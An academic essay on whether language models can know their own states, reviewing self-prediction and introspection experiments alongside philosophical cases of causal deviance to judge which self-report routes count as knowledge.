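A model that says "I got 408 by adding 340 and 68" claims that it took these steps and that they led to the answer. Reading its written reasoning is a good way to support the first claim, since different steps would have produced a different explanation. It doesn't support the second, because the model would cite the same steps even if they had played no part in producing the answer. The second claim needs other support, such as evidence that the model cannot solve problems of this kind without writing.

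If it has that support, and the steps did lead to the answer, the model can know how it reached its answer by reading what it wrote. In the same way, a bookkeeper who has forgotten a calculation can explain last month's total from her worksheet. When the model can answer a question from memory, citing the text would produce a false explanation, like those Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave.

A model may know that its written steps led to its answer, but it cannot tell from the text that nothing else influenced the answer. The experiments with hints are a good reason not to claim that nothing else did. The model must also read the steps properly. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, models given a finished chain of reasoning relied mainly on the answer stated in it and did not work through the steps again. A model that read its own reasoning this way could miss that a step it cited did not support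 its conclusion.

A system could check the second claim by experimenting on itself. Before citing a step, it could change the step, continue from there, and see whether its answer changed. Since sampling is random, it would have to run each version several times and compare the spread of answers. It would then be using the first loop to test the second, which would give it better grounds for its explanation than reading the text alone would.

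## Models trained on records of their own behaviour

A model that counts its answers or cites its reasoning has to read its own text each time it reports on itself. Training can remove that need. A golfer who studies videos of her swing may eventually feel that her elbow is bent without watching a video. Similarly, researchers can record what a model does, train it to predict or describe those records, and later question it with none of its own text in its context. Its reports can then satisfy Lindsey's internality criterion, even though it learned to make them from its own outputs.

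### Predicting one's own answers

Felix Binder and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Looking Inward*, using models that are now old. It had four steps.

1. They gave a model a prompt, such as "Near the summits of Mount", and recorded its answer, for instance "Fuji".
2. They picked out a simple property of the answer, such as its second letter, "u".
3. They trained the model to state that property when asked what the second letter of its response to the prompt would be. The training used 30,000 examples covering various prompts and properties.
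4. They tested the model on sets of prompts that it had not seen in training. It had to answer immediately, so it could not write "Fuji" first and then read it.

GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting its own behaviour rose from 32.6% to 49.4% after it was trained on records of that behaviour. It may only have learned patterns in the records, as a coach could learn a golfer's habits from videos. To test this, a second model was trained on the same records.

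| Model being predicted | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |

Llama was better than GPT-4o at predicting Llama's behaviour, although GPT-4o was the stronger model in general. Extra training didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off after 10,000 examples. However, GPT-3.5 was only 0.8 points better than another model at predicting GPT-3.5's behaviour.

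The models also learned how often they would give each answer, which the records left out. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter of its answer will be "a" 70% of the time, but the training examples gave only the most likely letter. In one such test, the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual frequencies was 8.7 after training on its own records, compared with 23.0 for models without this training and 21.3 after training on another model's records.

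In a follow-up, Binder and colleagues changed the behaviour that GPT-4o had learned to predict by training it further on 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about what GPT-4o would say. On new prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had only memorised the old records, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

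They suggest that the model simulates itself, working out internally what it would write and then finding the second letter. That would explain why the method failed for long outputs, since a model can perhaps work out one word in advance but not a whole story. Models did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of a response.

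The advantage also disappeared for a more useful kind of self-knowledge. Llama learned to predict with 74.5% accuracy whether hints or follow-up questions would sway its answers, but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy.

### A model and its near-twin

A model might predict its own behaviour better than another model can simply because the two models differ. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, criticise *Looking Inward* for not explicitly controlling for this. They compared 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random seed used in training.

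One experiment used pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". They measured a model's underlying preference directly as

Δ = log *P*(*S*₁) − log *P*(*S*₂)

where *P*(*S*) is the probability the model gives to sentence *S*. They also asked each model which sentence was better, and compared its stated preferences with its own Δ and with every other model's. If models have privileged access, a model's statements should match its own Δ better than they match a near-twin's. They didn't. The correlations were low, never above 0.25, and the similarity between two models predicted how well one's statements matched the other's preferences. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result.

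Song, Mahowald and Hu tested models that had not been specially trained to predict themselves, and they acknowledge that other models might do better. Their objection is also stronger against privileged access than against grounding. Suppose a woman predicts what her identical twin will order by asking herself what she would like. She may be as accurate about her sister as about herself, but only her prediction about herself depends on the appetite it describes. Similarly, a model that simulated itself would give a grounded report even if a nearly identical model could predict it equally well.

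Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested for a self-advantage without training the models first. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks:

- predict a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of one's own response;
- predict what one would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it;
- identify which of five similar questions produced a given response of one's own;
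- write clues to a secret word that a fresh copy of oneself can guess.

Models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.021). But this comparison doesn't separate self-access from similarity, which the near-twins were meant to do. In two of the tasks, the model or its copy reads the model's own output, so success may come from a familiar style. All the models scored above 90% on the clue task, so it hardly distinguished between them.

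Other results are mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behaviour more than explanations by other models, including stronger ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect an answer, and each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage for a model explaining itself, and general ability mattered at least as much as whether the model was explaining itself. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models that read a record of their own measured behaviour predicted their later behaviour with a correlation of 0.19, while an outside model with the same record reached 0.28. Any advantage models have in predicting themselves seems to depend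 heavily on the task.

### Accurate reports that bypass the state

A model's report can be accurate through causal bypassing, as when an injected vector for bread simply makes it say "bread". Morris and Plunkett, who named the problem, point out in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (2025) that training can cause it too. Suppose engineers train a model to take risks, and the training also stores the sentence "I am risk-seeking". The model then describes itself accurately, but it would give the same description if it lost its tendency to take risks, because the training produced the trait and the description separately.

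A model trained on records of its own behaviour may still know its stable traits when it reports them, just as a man can know his blood group from a card in his wallet. But the card wouldn't change if his blood group did. Morris and Plunkett want reports that depend on the state itself, because these are more likely to stay accurate in situations that training did not cover.

Lindsey's test of whether a model detects an injection was originally thought to avoid the problem. A reader replied with the case of a playwright who will win $1,000 if she works the word "aardvark" into a play. In a scene about brain stimulation, she has a patient say yes, he feels something, and he sees an aardvark. She writes the "yes" only to prepare for the aardvark. A model steered towards bread might likewise report an injection only to bring up bread. Lindsey's prompt inviting the model to talk about any concept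 was a response to this objection.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest demonstration of causal bypassing. The researchers trained small models to report internal quantities, such as how active a particular neuron was when the model processed a particular word. After ordinary training, the reports correlated strongly with the true values on new text. The researchers then replaced the neuron's value with a random one while the model was running. For neurons in late layers, at words well before the question, the reports were no better than chance.

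Suppose a neuron is usually active on the names of cities. A model can learn to report high activity whenever it reads "Paris", using other signals that the word produces. It will usually be right, but the model's report won't change if someone switches the neuron off. This all happens inside the network, without the model reading any of its own output.

Tang and colleagues largely fixed the problem by replacing values during training as well. They minimised a combined error:

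*L* = *w L*_natural + (1 − *w*) *L*_replaced + *β L*_drift

The first term measures errors about natural values, and the second measures errors about values the researchers substituted. The third penalises changes in the model's ordinary behaviour, and *w* and *β* set the balance between the terms. A model can keep the second term low only by tracking the neuron itself. The new training improved reports of substituted values without making reports of natural values worse, and it helped most on unfamiliar kinds of text. The skill did not transfer to neurons or layers outside the training. For neurons, the reports were numbers from an added output layer, not sentences, and the researchers accept that one could call the result a probe.

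### Training on the model's current state

In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trains models to describe their internal workings in conversation. He compares this ability to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. Many of his questions are about *experts*, alternative sub-networks within a layer. A component called a router chooses a few experts for each token, and the model might have to name the one that the router at layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". Other questions concern the model's uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy in bits, or the layer at which its prediction stopped changing.

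Geiping counts a trained report as proprioception under three conditions:

1. The state exists independently of the report, and someone with full access to the model can check it.
2. The state is internal, so nobody can read it directly from the model's text.
3. Natural changes in the state change the report, even when the visible text stays the same.

The third condition is a demanding form of grounding. Geiping argues that meeting it requires training on labels (the correct answers) that describe the model as it is now. Each training step alters the model, so labels go out of date. Suppose the router sent "cat" to expert 12 when the researchers recorded it, but now sends it to expert 40. Training still rewards the outdated answer "12", so the model can improve its score only by learning which old labels go with which words. It therefore learns to infer the answer from the surrounding text.

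To prevent this, Geiping takes each label from the same run of the network that the training is about to correct. He also gives less weight to answers that a simple table of each word's most common label could supply. A second stage repeats the training on conversations the model generated itself.

The models learned most of the tasks. They easily learned to name experts, but could not learn to report the leading expert's share of the routing weight. Even models with up to 256 experts per layer, where a guess would be right as rarely as once in 256 tries, became what Geiping calls "(somewhat)" accurate. When a correct answer had changed during training, the models mostly gave the current one.

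Two further tests give less clear evidence on the third condition. Rounding differences sometimes change which of two nearly tied experts the router chooses, even though the text is identical. In these cases the model could name one of the two, but could only guess which had been chosen. Geiping also forced the router to make different choices. The model's reports were still more accurate than chance in most versions of this test, but not when he replaced the top expert with a random one. The reports therefore seem to depend partly on the router's actual choice and partly on other information that usually accompanies it.

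A model trained on labels that describe its earlier behaviour can still learn to describe its current behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to say whether their answer would change if part of the prompt, such as a hint, were removed. The labels described each model as it was before training, and a penalty limited, but didn't eliminate, drift in its behaviour. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the main model's explanation fitted the new behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time on three tasks. Without the penalty, explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

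The two results may be compatible. An old expert number is wrong once the router has changed, whereas most of Guo and colleagues' labels probably remained correct because behaviour changed little. A model that answered from its current tendencies would then still get most of the training answers right. When Guo and colleagues altered activations in the model trained with the penalty, the effects on its answers and on its explanations correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.527 without the penalty. The explanations of the model trained with the penalty apparently drew on many of the mechanisms that produced its behaviour.

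### Testing for a shared cause

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau ask whether such a connection can reveal grounded reports without anyone checking what the reports say. They trained a model to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might choose between washing machines that differ in price, noise and three other respects. The value of an option *x* to a character was

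*U*(*x*) = Σ_i *p_i* (*x_i* − min_i) / (max_i − min_i)

where *p_i* is how much the character cares about feature *i*, and min and max are the ends of that feature's range. The researchers chose the weights at random and never showed them to the model, which had to pick them up from the choices it was trained to make. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to state the weights it had used.

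Early in training, the weights implied by the model's choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but its stated weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with those its choices implied. Later these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Information about the preferences had also moved to earlier layers, where the mechanisms that produce verbal reports could perhaps use it.

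The researchers then built 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair chose equally well, but only one reported its weights accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each learned component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between these two patterns averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others. They also switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many components as the accurate ones did to recover the same share of their normal behaviour.

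This is good evidence that an accurate report and the choices it describes can both come from the stored preferences. But the test separates groups of models more reliably than individual models, because the scores overlap. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", a model that gives true reports by an ungrounded method. They used simple, artificial preferences, and the model was playing a character, so its reports are about itself only in a limited sense.

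### Does the training history matter?

Whether a report's present route runs through output and whether the report depends on the state are separate questions, and all four combinations occur.

| Present route | Report depends on the state | Report does not depend on the state |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | A neuron's activity, after training with replaced values | A late-layer neuron's activity, after ordinary training |
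| Through output | Temperature calculated from a passage and its logits | Temperature guessed as "HIGH" because the prompt asked for a crazy sentence |

A critic could accept this and still distrust an internal route that a model learned from its own behaviour, because the model may only be repeating an old observation about itself. This can happen. The golfer's videos might have taught her to notice when her elbow is bent, or they might have taught her only that it bends when she is tired, so that she now says "my elbow is bent" whenever she feels tired. The two histories look the same, but she will give the right answer on a day when she is tired and her elbow is straight only if she learned to notice the elbow itself.

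The training experiments suggest that a history of learning from behaviour does not cause the fault. Tang and colleagues took their labels from the network's activations rather than its outputs, yet ordinary training still produced causal bypassing. Guo and colleagues used labels based on behaviour, and their models' explanations matched the models' current behaviour better than the old labels did. Researchers can use a model's history to identify shortcuts it may have learned, but to find out whether it uses them, they have to change the state and see whether the report changes too.

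People's most secure self-knowledge has a similar history. Geiping notes that people fine-tune their sense of limb position partly by watching themselves move. If learning from visible behaviour prevented someone from later knowing the same thing from the inside, a person could not know by feeling that her legs were crossed. A child also learns the word "angry" from adults who can see only her face and behaviour, but that is no reason to doubt that, as an adult, she can tell she is angry without observing herself.

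## Which features make a loop deviant

If some loops through a system's output are deviant, they must have a fault that sound loops lack. Critics have proposed eight candidates, some openly and some by implication. A candidate fails if sound loops have it too, or if deviant loops can lack it. Philosophers of perception, action and knowledge have invented many cases in which features that usually occur together are separated, and these cases help to test the eight candidates.

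### The route leaves the system

Lindsey's internality condition is a version of this complaint, though he applies it only to introspection. The idea that an outside link can spoil a causal chain has more support in the philosophy of action. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* discusses a 1979 case by Christopher Peacocke, in which a neurophysiologist reads a patient's intention from his brain and stimulates his nerves so that his body moves exactly as the patient intended. The patient's intention causes the movement, and a different intention would have caused a different one. Yet Peacocke denies that the patient acts, because the patient did not originate the movement. For a movement to count as an action, Peacocke requires it to vary with the content of the intention, and he stipulates that the causal chain must not run through another person's intentions.

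John Bishop described an assistant who holds the wires that connect a patient's nerves. The patient can move only because the assistant deliberately holds the wires, but the patient still seems to be the one who acts. According to Buckareff's *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Myles Brand thought that any link through a second agent was disqualifying, while Bishop objected only when the second agent takes over control. Unlike the assistant, the neurophysiologist decides how the patient's body will move, even if his policy is always to follow the patient's intentions.

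Bishop tried to explain the difference by where information about the movement goes. Normally it returns to the mover's brain, but in Peacocke's case it goes to the neurophysiologist. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* objects that the neurophysiologist could pass it on to the patient without giving the patient any more control. The dispute remains open, but the problem seems to lie in what the second agent does rather than in where that agent is, since the assistant is also outside the patient's body.

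An outside link also matters less for knowledge than for action. An action has to be the agent's own doing, whereas people get much of their knowledge from one another. The man who forgot a car accident and was later told about it by his friend knows what happened, even though the causal chain ran through the friend's intentions.

Perception can also depend on a link outside the body. Lewis (1980), in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, describes a prosthetic eye made of a small television camera, a computer and electrodes in the brain. He admits that the eye seems more convincing if the computer is surgically implanted than if the user carries it in a knapsack, and less convincing still if the computer is elsewhere and connected by radio. It also seems more convincing if no part of the device has a will of its own. But he thinks these preferences only reflect how closely the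 device resembles a natural eye, and he sees no need to limit how it works. If a radio link doesn't stop a blind person from seeing, it's hard to understand why a link through a page or a screen should stop someone from knowing her own state.

### Others can use the same evidence as cheaply

Song and colleagues hold that a process isn't introspection if it relies on evidence that outsiders can use just as easily. Such a process can still produce knowledge, since the patient in their thermometer example knows that she has a fever.

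Private routes can also fail to give knowledge. Pritchard (2012), in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, describes Alvin, whose brain lesion causes him to believe that he has a brain lesion. A belief formed this way is bound to be true, and nobody else could learn of Alvin's lesion this way. Yet Alvin doesn't know that he has the lesion, although a surgeon who has seen the scan does. Pritchard argues that this is because Alvin's belief doesn't come from a cognitive ability, which would have to be reliable and fit in with his other ways of forming beliefs.

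### The evidence could concern someone else

Zakharova objects that a model reading a text still has to establish whose text it is. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* mentions a 1963 experiment by Nielsen in which participants watched somebody else's hand moving in exact step with their own and strongly believed that it was theirs. Suppose one of them concluded, only from watching, that her hand was moving to the left. She would be right, but only because the other hand happened to be moving the same way.

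The problem in this case is that the hand was someone else's. With the crossed legs in the mirror, a mix-up was only possible, so the judgement is not immune to misidentification but is still knowledge. A mix-up would have to actually happen, or be a serious risk, to stop the judgement from being knowledge.

### The route needs inference

Some philosophers require introspection to be direct. A person who learns of her own belief by inference, like Moran's patient in psychoanalysis, may be unable to endorse it, but she still knows that she has it.

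Lewis considers a person whose visual experiences differ from the scene before her eyes in a systematic way that she knows how to correct for. He isn't sure whether she *sees*. It's much clearer that she could know what is in front of her, just as a driver who knows that her fuel gauge reads ten litres too low can add ten and know how much fuel she has.

The boundary between experience and inference is also vague. Lewis points out that Holmes will believe more than Watson from the same visual experience. Some of what either man believes comes from the experience itself and some from unconscious inference, but Lewis doesn't try to draw the line between them. If that line is so hard to draw, it is a poor way to separate knowledge from ignorance.

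The philosopher Keith Lehrer describes a case in which a person seems to need *more* inference. Sankey (2022), in *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue*, quotes it from Lehrer's *Theory of Knowledge* (1990). A surgeon implants a tiny, accurate thermometer in Mr Truetemp's head, together with a computer that makes him think of the temperature it records. He doesn't know the device is there. He is only slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, and he never checks his thoughts against a thermometer. He thinks, correctly, that it is 104 degrees.

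Lehrer says that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, since Truetemp has no idea whether such thoughts are reliable. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, and a committed reliabilist may insist that Truetemp does know. The same dispute would arise if the device measured his blood pressure and he found himself thinking the correct figure. If he does lack something, he could get it by comparing his thoughts with a blood-pressure monitor's readings for a few weeks and inferring that his thoughts were reliable.

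### The report does not vary systematically with the state

Lewis proposes that someone sees only if different scenes would have produced correspondingly different experiences. In one of his cases, electrodes in a blind man's brain give him the experience of a particular landscape whenever the light in front of him is bright enough. By chance, he is facing such a landscape. The scene causes an experience that matches it, but he doesn't see, because any other bright scene would have produced the same experience.

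The case of the nervous witness whose hand jerks onto "yes" is similar. A sudden noise or shivering could also have made her hand jerk, so her answer doesn't reliably indicate that she is nervous.

We can adapt Lewis's condition to self-reports. Let *r*(*s*) be the report that a state *s* would produce. The condition then has two parts:

1. For a large class of possible states, *r*(*s*) closely matches *s*.
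2. The class divides into many groups, and *r*(*s*) differs from *r*(*s′*) whenever *s* and *s′* belong to different groups.

The second part excludes reports that are accurate only because they are uninformative. A model that always says its sampling temperature is between 0 and 2 may never be wrong, but it is like a person in pitch darkness, whose experience matches every dark scene equally well. A model that correctly answers HIGH or LOW divides the settings into two groups, and one that calculates the temperature to the nearest tenth divides them into 21. Lewis accepts that dependence comes in degrees and has borderline cases.

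Dependence doesn't require frequent success. Lewis imagines a prosthetic eye with a loose wire. The user experiences meaningless splotches most of the time, but he sees whenever the wire touches its contact. Likewise, Opus 4.1 missed most injected concepts, but that doesn't show that it lacked knowledge of the ones it detected.

Pritchard's lottery example suggests that a belief can be very likely to be right and still not be knowledge, because it doesn't depend on the fact it is about. Lottie has a losing ticket and, going only by the long odds, believes that it lost. She is right, but she doesn't know it until she reads the result in the newspaper, even though a misprint may be more likely than a win. A model that reports a temperature of 1 only because most users choose that setting is like Lottie before she reads the result.

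Yet people sometimes know things without this kind of dependence. Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his block of flats and believes a few minutes later that it is in the basement. He would have believed the same if the bag had snagged on the third floor. Pritchard thinks that Ernie knows where the bag is, provided that the chute is in good order, because his belief could not easily have been false. Philosophers call such a true belief *safe*. A man who knows his blood group from a card may be in the same position. So if a self-report doesn't vary with the state, the system hasn't gained knowledge of the state through the loop, but it may have that knowledge from another source.

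Philosophers also disagree about which kind of dependence matters. In Lewis's hardest case, a man's eyes work normally, but a censor would intervene if the scene were going to give him any experience other than the one he is having. The scene happens to produce that experience, so the censor does nothing. Lewis concludes that the man doesn't see, since he would have had the same experience whatever was in front of him.

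Le Catt (1982), in *Censored Vision*, replies that the viewer clearly does see. A different scene would have produced a different signal in the visual system. If that signal had somehow been different *after* the censor had checked the scene and stood down, the experience would have been different too. Each step depends on the one before, even though the experience does not depend on the scene. Le Catt calls this *stepwise dependence* and counts it as enough for seeing.

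A company's filter could put a model in the same position. Suppose the model correctly calculates that its temperature is 0.5 and answers LOW. If it had answered HIGH, the filter would have changed the answer to LOW. The published report fails Lewis's 1980 standard but passes Le Catt's. Le Catt's verdict seems better as an account of what the model knows, since the model's calculation would have changed with the temperature. But users can learn nothing about the temperature from the published answer, so a report can express self-knowledge without being useful evidence to others. If training had instead taught the model to conclude LOW whatever it calculated, the censor would be part of the mechanism itself, and Le Catt allows that the verdict is unclear in such cases.

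### Neither design nor learning established the route

The philosopher Berent Enç proposed a function-based account of deviance in his book *How We Act* (2003). On this account, an intention causes an action in the right way if the mechanism is working as it is supposed to, and in natural agents natural selection determines what it is supposed to do. In his review of the book, Bishop specifies that if a cause *C* leads to an effect *S* through an intermediate step *X*, the fact that *X* results in *S* must explain why *C* causes *X*.

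Otto's notebook fits this condition well. When Otto learns something, he writes it down so that he can later look up what he believes. The account also explains why Alvin's belief is defective, since his lesion doesn't have the function of informing him of anything. Lindsey's "love" example is similar to Alvin's case. Stimulating neurons for a different word would have produced a different report, so the report varies with the state. But nothing in the model's training or design gave that push towards a word the function of informing the model of what it was thinking about.

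Enç uses the example of an actor to argue that the same causal structure can be deviant on one occasion and not on another. The actor has to appear nervous on stage, and his intention to do so makes him nervous, so he appears nervous just as he intended. The first time, this happens by accident. Later he forms the intention in order to make himself nervous, and he then makes himself appear nervous intentionally. In the same way, a split-brain patient might at first frown by chance at a wrong guess and later rely on his frowns. Bishop doubts that the example rules out explaining deviance by the structure of the causal chain, partly because Enç's own condition about intermediate steps looks structural.

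Enç's condition is too strict when applied to a whole loop. Anger doesn't tighten a man's jaw so that he can learn of his anger from his reflection in a shop window, and engineers didn't introduce sampling temperature so that models could estimate it from their sentences. Both states leave traces for other reasons, and the skill lies in reading them. People can learn to read signs that nobody designed, as a sailor does when she predicts rain from the clouds. Design or learning therefore seems to matter mainly for the part of a loop that reads the trace.

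Function-based accounts also have trouble with systems that have no history. The best-known objection of this kind is to theories that explain mental content by natural selection. It uses Swampman, introduced by Davidson in 1987, a perfect double of a person that comes into existence by chance. He has no evolutionary past, so nothing in him has a selected function, yet many people think he would have thoughts like anyone else. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, notes that some defenders dismiss the case because their theories concern only real organisms, and argues that this reply fails. The reply is even less help with language models, which are real and sometimes acquire abilities that nobody intended. For example, the model that learned to describe the weights behind its choices had never been trained to report them.

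In *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, Lalor (1998) proposes a compromise: Swampman's states can come to have content, but only if the structures behind them persist for a causal reason, which gives those structures a function. A loop that arose by accident could gain a function in a similar way, if a system kept using it because it worked. But its first accurate reports might be just as good as its later ones. If the loop was already reliable and already varied with the state, it's hard to believe that the first reports became knowledge only once the system had kept the loop for long enough.

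Design isn't sufficient either. The surgeon designed Truetemp's device to give him correct beliefs about the temperature, but many philosophers still deny that he knows it. Sankey suggests that Truetemp has a reliable process but not a skill, because he has never practised judging the temperature with the device the way an archer practises with a bow. Truetemp also isn't curious about where his thoughts come from, though this is a side effect of the surgery. If Sankey is right, Truetemp has to learn the skill himself before he can know the temperature.

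### The system cannot tell when someone has tampered with the route

Sterelny's worry about Otto's notebook, that its owner could be deceived without noticing, applies to most loops. Pritchard discusses a well-known case that shows how this risk can matter even when nobody has interfered. Barney looks at a real barn in an area where most of the apparent barns are only façades. His eyes are working well and his belief is true, but Pritchard concludes that he doesn't know he is seeing a barn. His belief isn't safe, because he could easily have looked at a façade and believed the same thing. A model reading one of its own unaltered replies would be in the same position if users frequently rewrote its replies and it could not tell which ones they had changed.

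Being unable to detect tampering does much less harm when tampering is rare. Lewis imagines a man who has to do business with Martians but cannot stand the sight of them. A hypnotist arranges for him to see a nice black cat whenever a Martian is in front of him. He cannot tell the false cats from real ones, but Lewis thinks he sees perfectly well when no Martians are around. Similarly, people who failed to notice the substituted words in their headphones can learn what they said by listening to themselves at home.

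Tampering that has actually happened can make a loop deviant. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* describes a person who tries to control her movements by watching an arrangement of mirrors and fake images. If she succeeds, it is an accident, even though her intention caused the movement and visual information reached her brain, because that information didn't come from the movement it seemed to show.

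A system may be able to detect some tampering with its outputs. Opus 4.1 usually disowned words that Lindsey had inserted into its response, though he could get it to accept them by also injecting a matching concept into its activations. Such checks make knowledge more secure, but requiring a check that always works would rule out ordinary memory, since Inga couldn't tell if a surgeon had altered hers.

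### The state is adjusted to fit the report

Pritchard's character Temp judges the temperature of a room by reading a thermometer. The thermometer is broken and its readings fluctuate at random. But a helper hidden in the room controls the heating, and whenever Temp looks at the thermometer, the helper makes the room match the reading. Temp's beliefs are always true and could not easily have been false. He still doesn't know the temperature, because his beliefs should respond to the temperature, but the helper is making the temperature match his beliefs. Pritchard calls this the wrong *direction of fit*.

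A self-report could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a model guesses its sampling temperature at random, and the service that hosts it then changes the setting to match the guess. The change makes the report correct but doesn't give the model self-knowledge.

In a related case from Lewis, a computer monitors a man's brain, predicts his next hallucination and projects a matching scene on a screen in front of him. His experience always matches the scene, but he doesn't see the screen, because earlier events in his brain caused both. So if a report must depend *causally* on the state, Temp and the man with the screen already fail, and direction of fit adds nothing new. It is a separate requirement only if the theorist asks just for a reliable match. Pritchard's solution is to require that true beliefs result from the person's cognitive ability. Broncano-Berrocal (2014), in *Anti-Luck (Too Weak)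 Virtue Epistemology*, argues that this still doesn't guarantee the right direction.

Reports about one's own mind are unusual because the wrong direction of fit is sometimes harmless. A woman whose brother asks about her plans for Christmas may think for a moment and say, "I'm going to stay at home." She forms this intention only as she answers. Her statement is true because she made it true, but she still knows what she intends better than anyone. Unlike Temp, she settles the matter herself, for her own reasons, and doesn't claim to have discovered an existing intention. The men who heard false heartbeats may be a mixed case, right about how they felt by the end but not about how they had felt at first.

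### The earlier cases compared

Every report in the table is assumed to be true. "Yes" means the case has the feature in the column heading. A question mark means that theorists would disagree or that the answer depends on details.

| Case | Leaves system | Others can use it | Could concern another | Inference | No systematic dependence | No design or learning | Tampering undetectable | State fitted to report | Deviant? |
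|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous witness's hand hits "yes" | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Model asked for a crazy sentence answers HIGH | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Temperature calculated from text and logits | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Stimulation makes a model say "love" | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
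| Opus 4.1 reports an injected concept | no | no | no | ? | no | ? | yes | no | ? |
| Man sees his clenched jaw | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | ? | yes | no | no |
| Swapped photograph undoes a slip | yes | yes | yes | ? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Speaker hears herself say "grey" | yes | yes | yes | ? | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Recording happens to match a slip | yes | yes | yes | ? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
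| Split-brain patient corrects himself after a frown | yes | yes | ? | ? | no | ? | yes | no | no |
| Otto looks up what he believes | ? | yes | yes | ? | no | no | yes | ? | no |
| System counts its own ten answers | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Neuron report after ordinary training | no | yes | no | ? | yes | no | yes | no | ? |
| Neuron report after training with replaced values | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes | no | no |

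These cases are not a random sample, so counting them would prove little. But one sound report from a loop with a given feature is enough to show that the feature doesn't make a loop deviant. Calculating from logits is a good way for a model to learn its temperature, even though the route leaves the system, uses evidence that others can use, could concern another model's text and requires inference. However, a route through sampled text fails Lindsey's test for introspection, shared evidence rules out privileged access, evidence that could concern someone else rules out immunity to misidentification, and inference rules out directness.

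A lack of systematic dependence is the best guide to deviance in the table. Four of the five clearly deviant cases have this fault, and none of the sound ones do. The exception is the "love" example, in which the word varies with the stimulation but the model doesn't recognise its own state. That fault is closer to a missing skill, so design and learning are relevant, although nobody has to have designed every step of the route. Undetectable tampering is possible in every row, so its possibility cannot separate the sound cases from the deviant ones. Tampering threatens knowledge when it is common or has already happened. Changing the state to fit the report is a fault when the report is supposed to describe an existing state, but none of the earlier cases clearly has that fault.

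Several of the question marks reflect wider disputes. Clark and Chalmers would say that Otto's route never leaves his mind, while Adams and Aizawa would say it does. Carruthers would find inference where others see none, and Shoemaker would change some of the plain answers about whether the evidence could concern someone else. Under Comșa and Shanahan's definition, the report in the "love" example seems acceptable, but Lindsey rejects it.

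The dependence test is open to dispute. *Perception as Controlled Hallucination* argues that a perceived object must help *produce* the experience, not just make a difference to it. Applied to self-reports, this view might rule out some that pass Lewis's test. The neuron reports after ordinary training raise the opposite question of whether a report can be knowledge when the state it describes makes no difference to it. These reports are usually right on natural text, so someone who thinks Ernie knows where his rubbish is might say that the model knows how active its neuron is. Morris and Plunkett would probably point out that the reports failed when researchers replaced the neuron's value.
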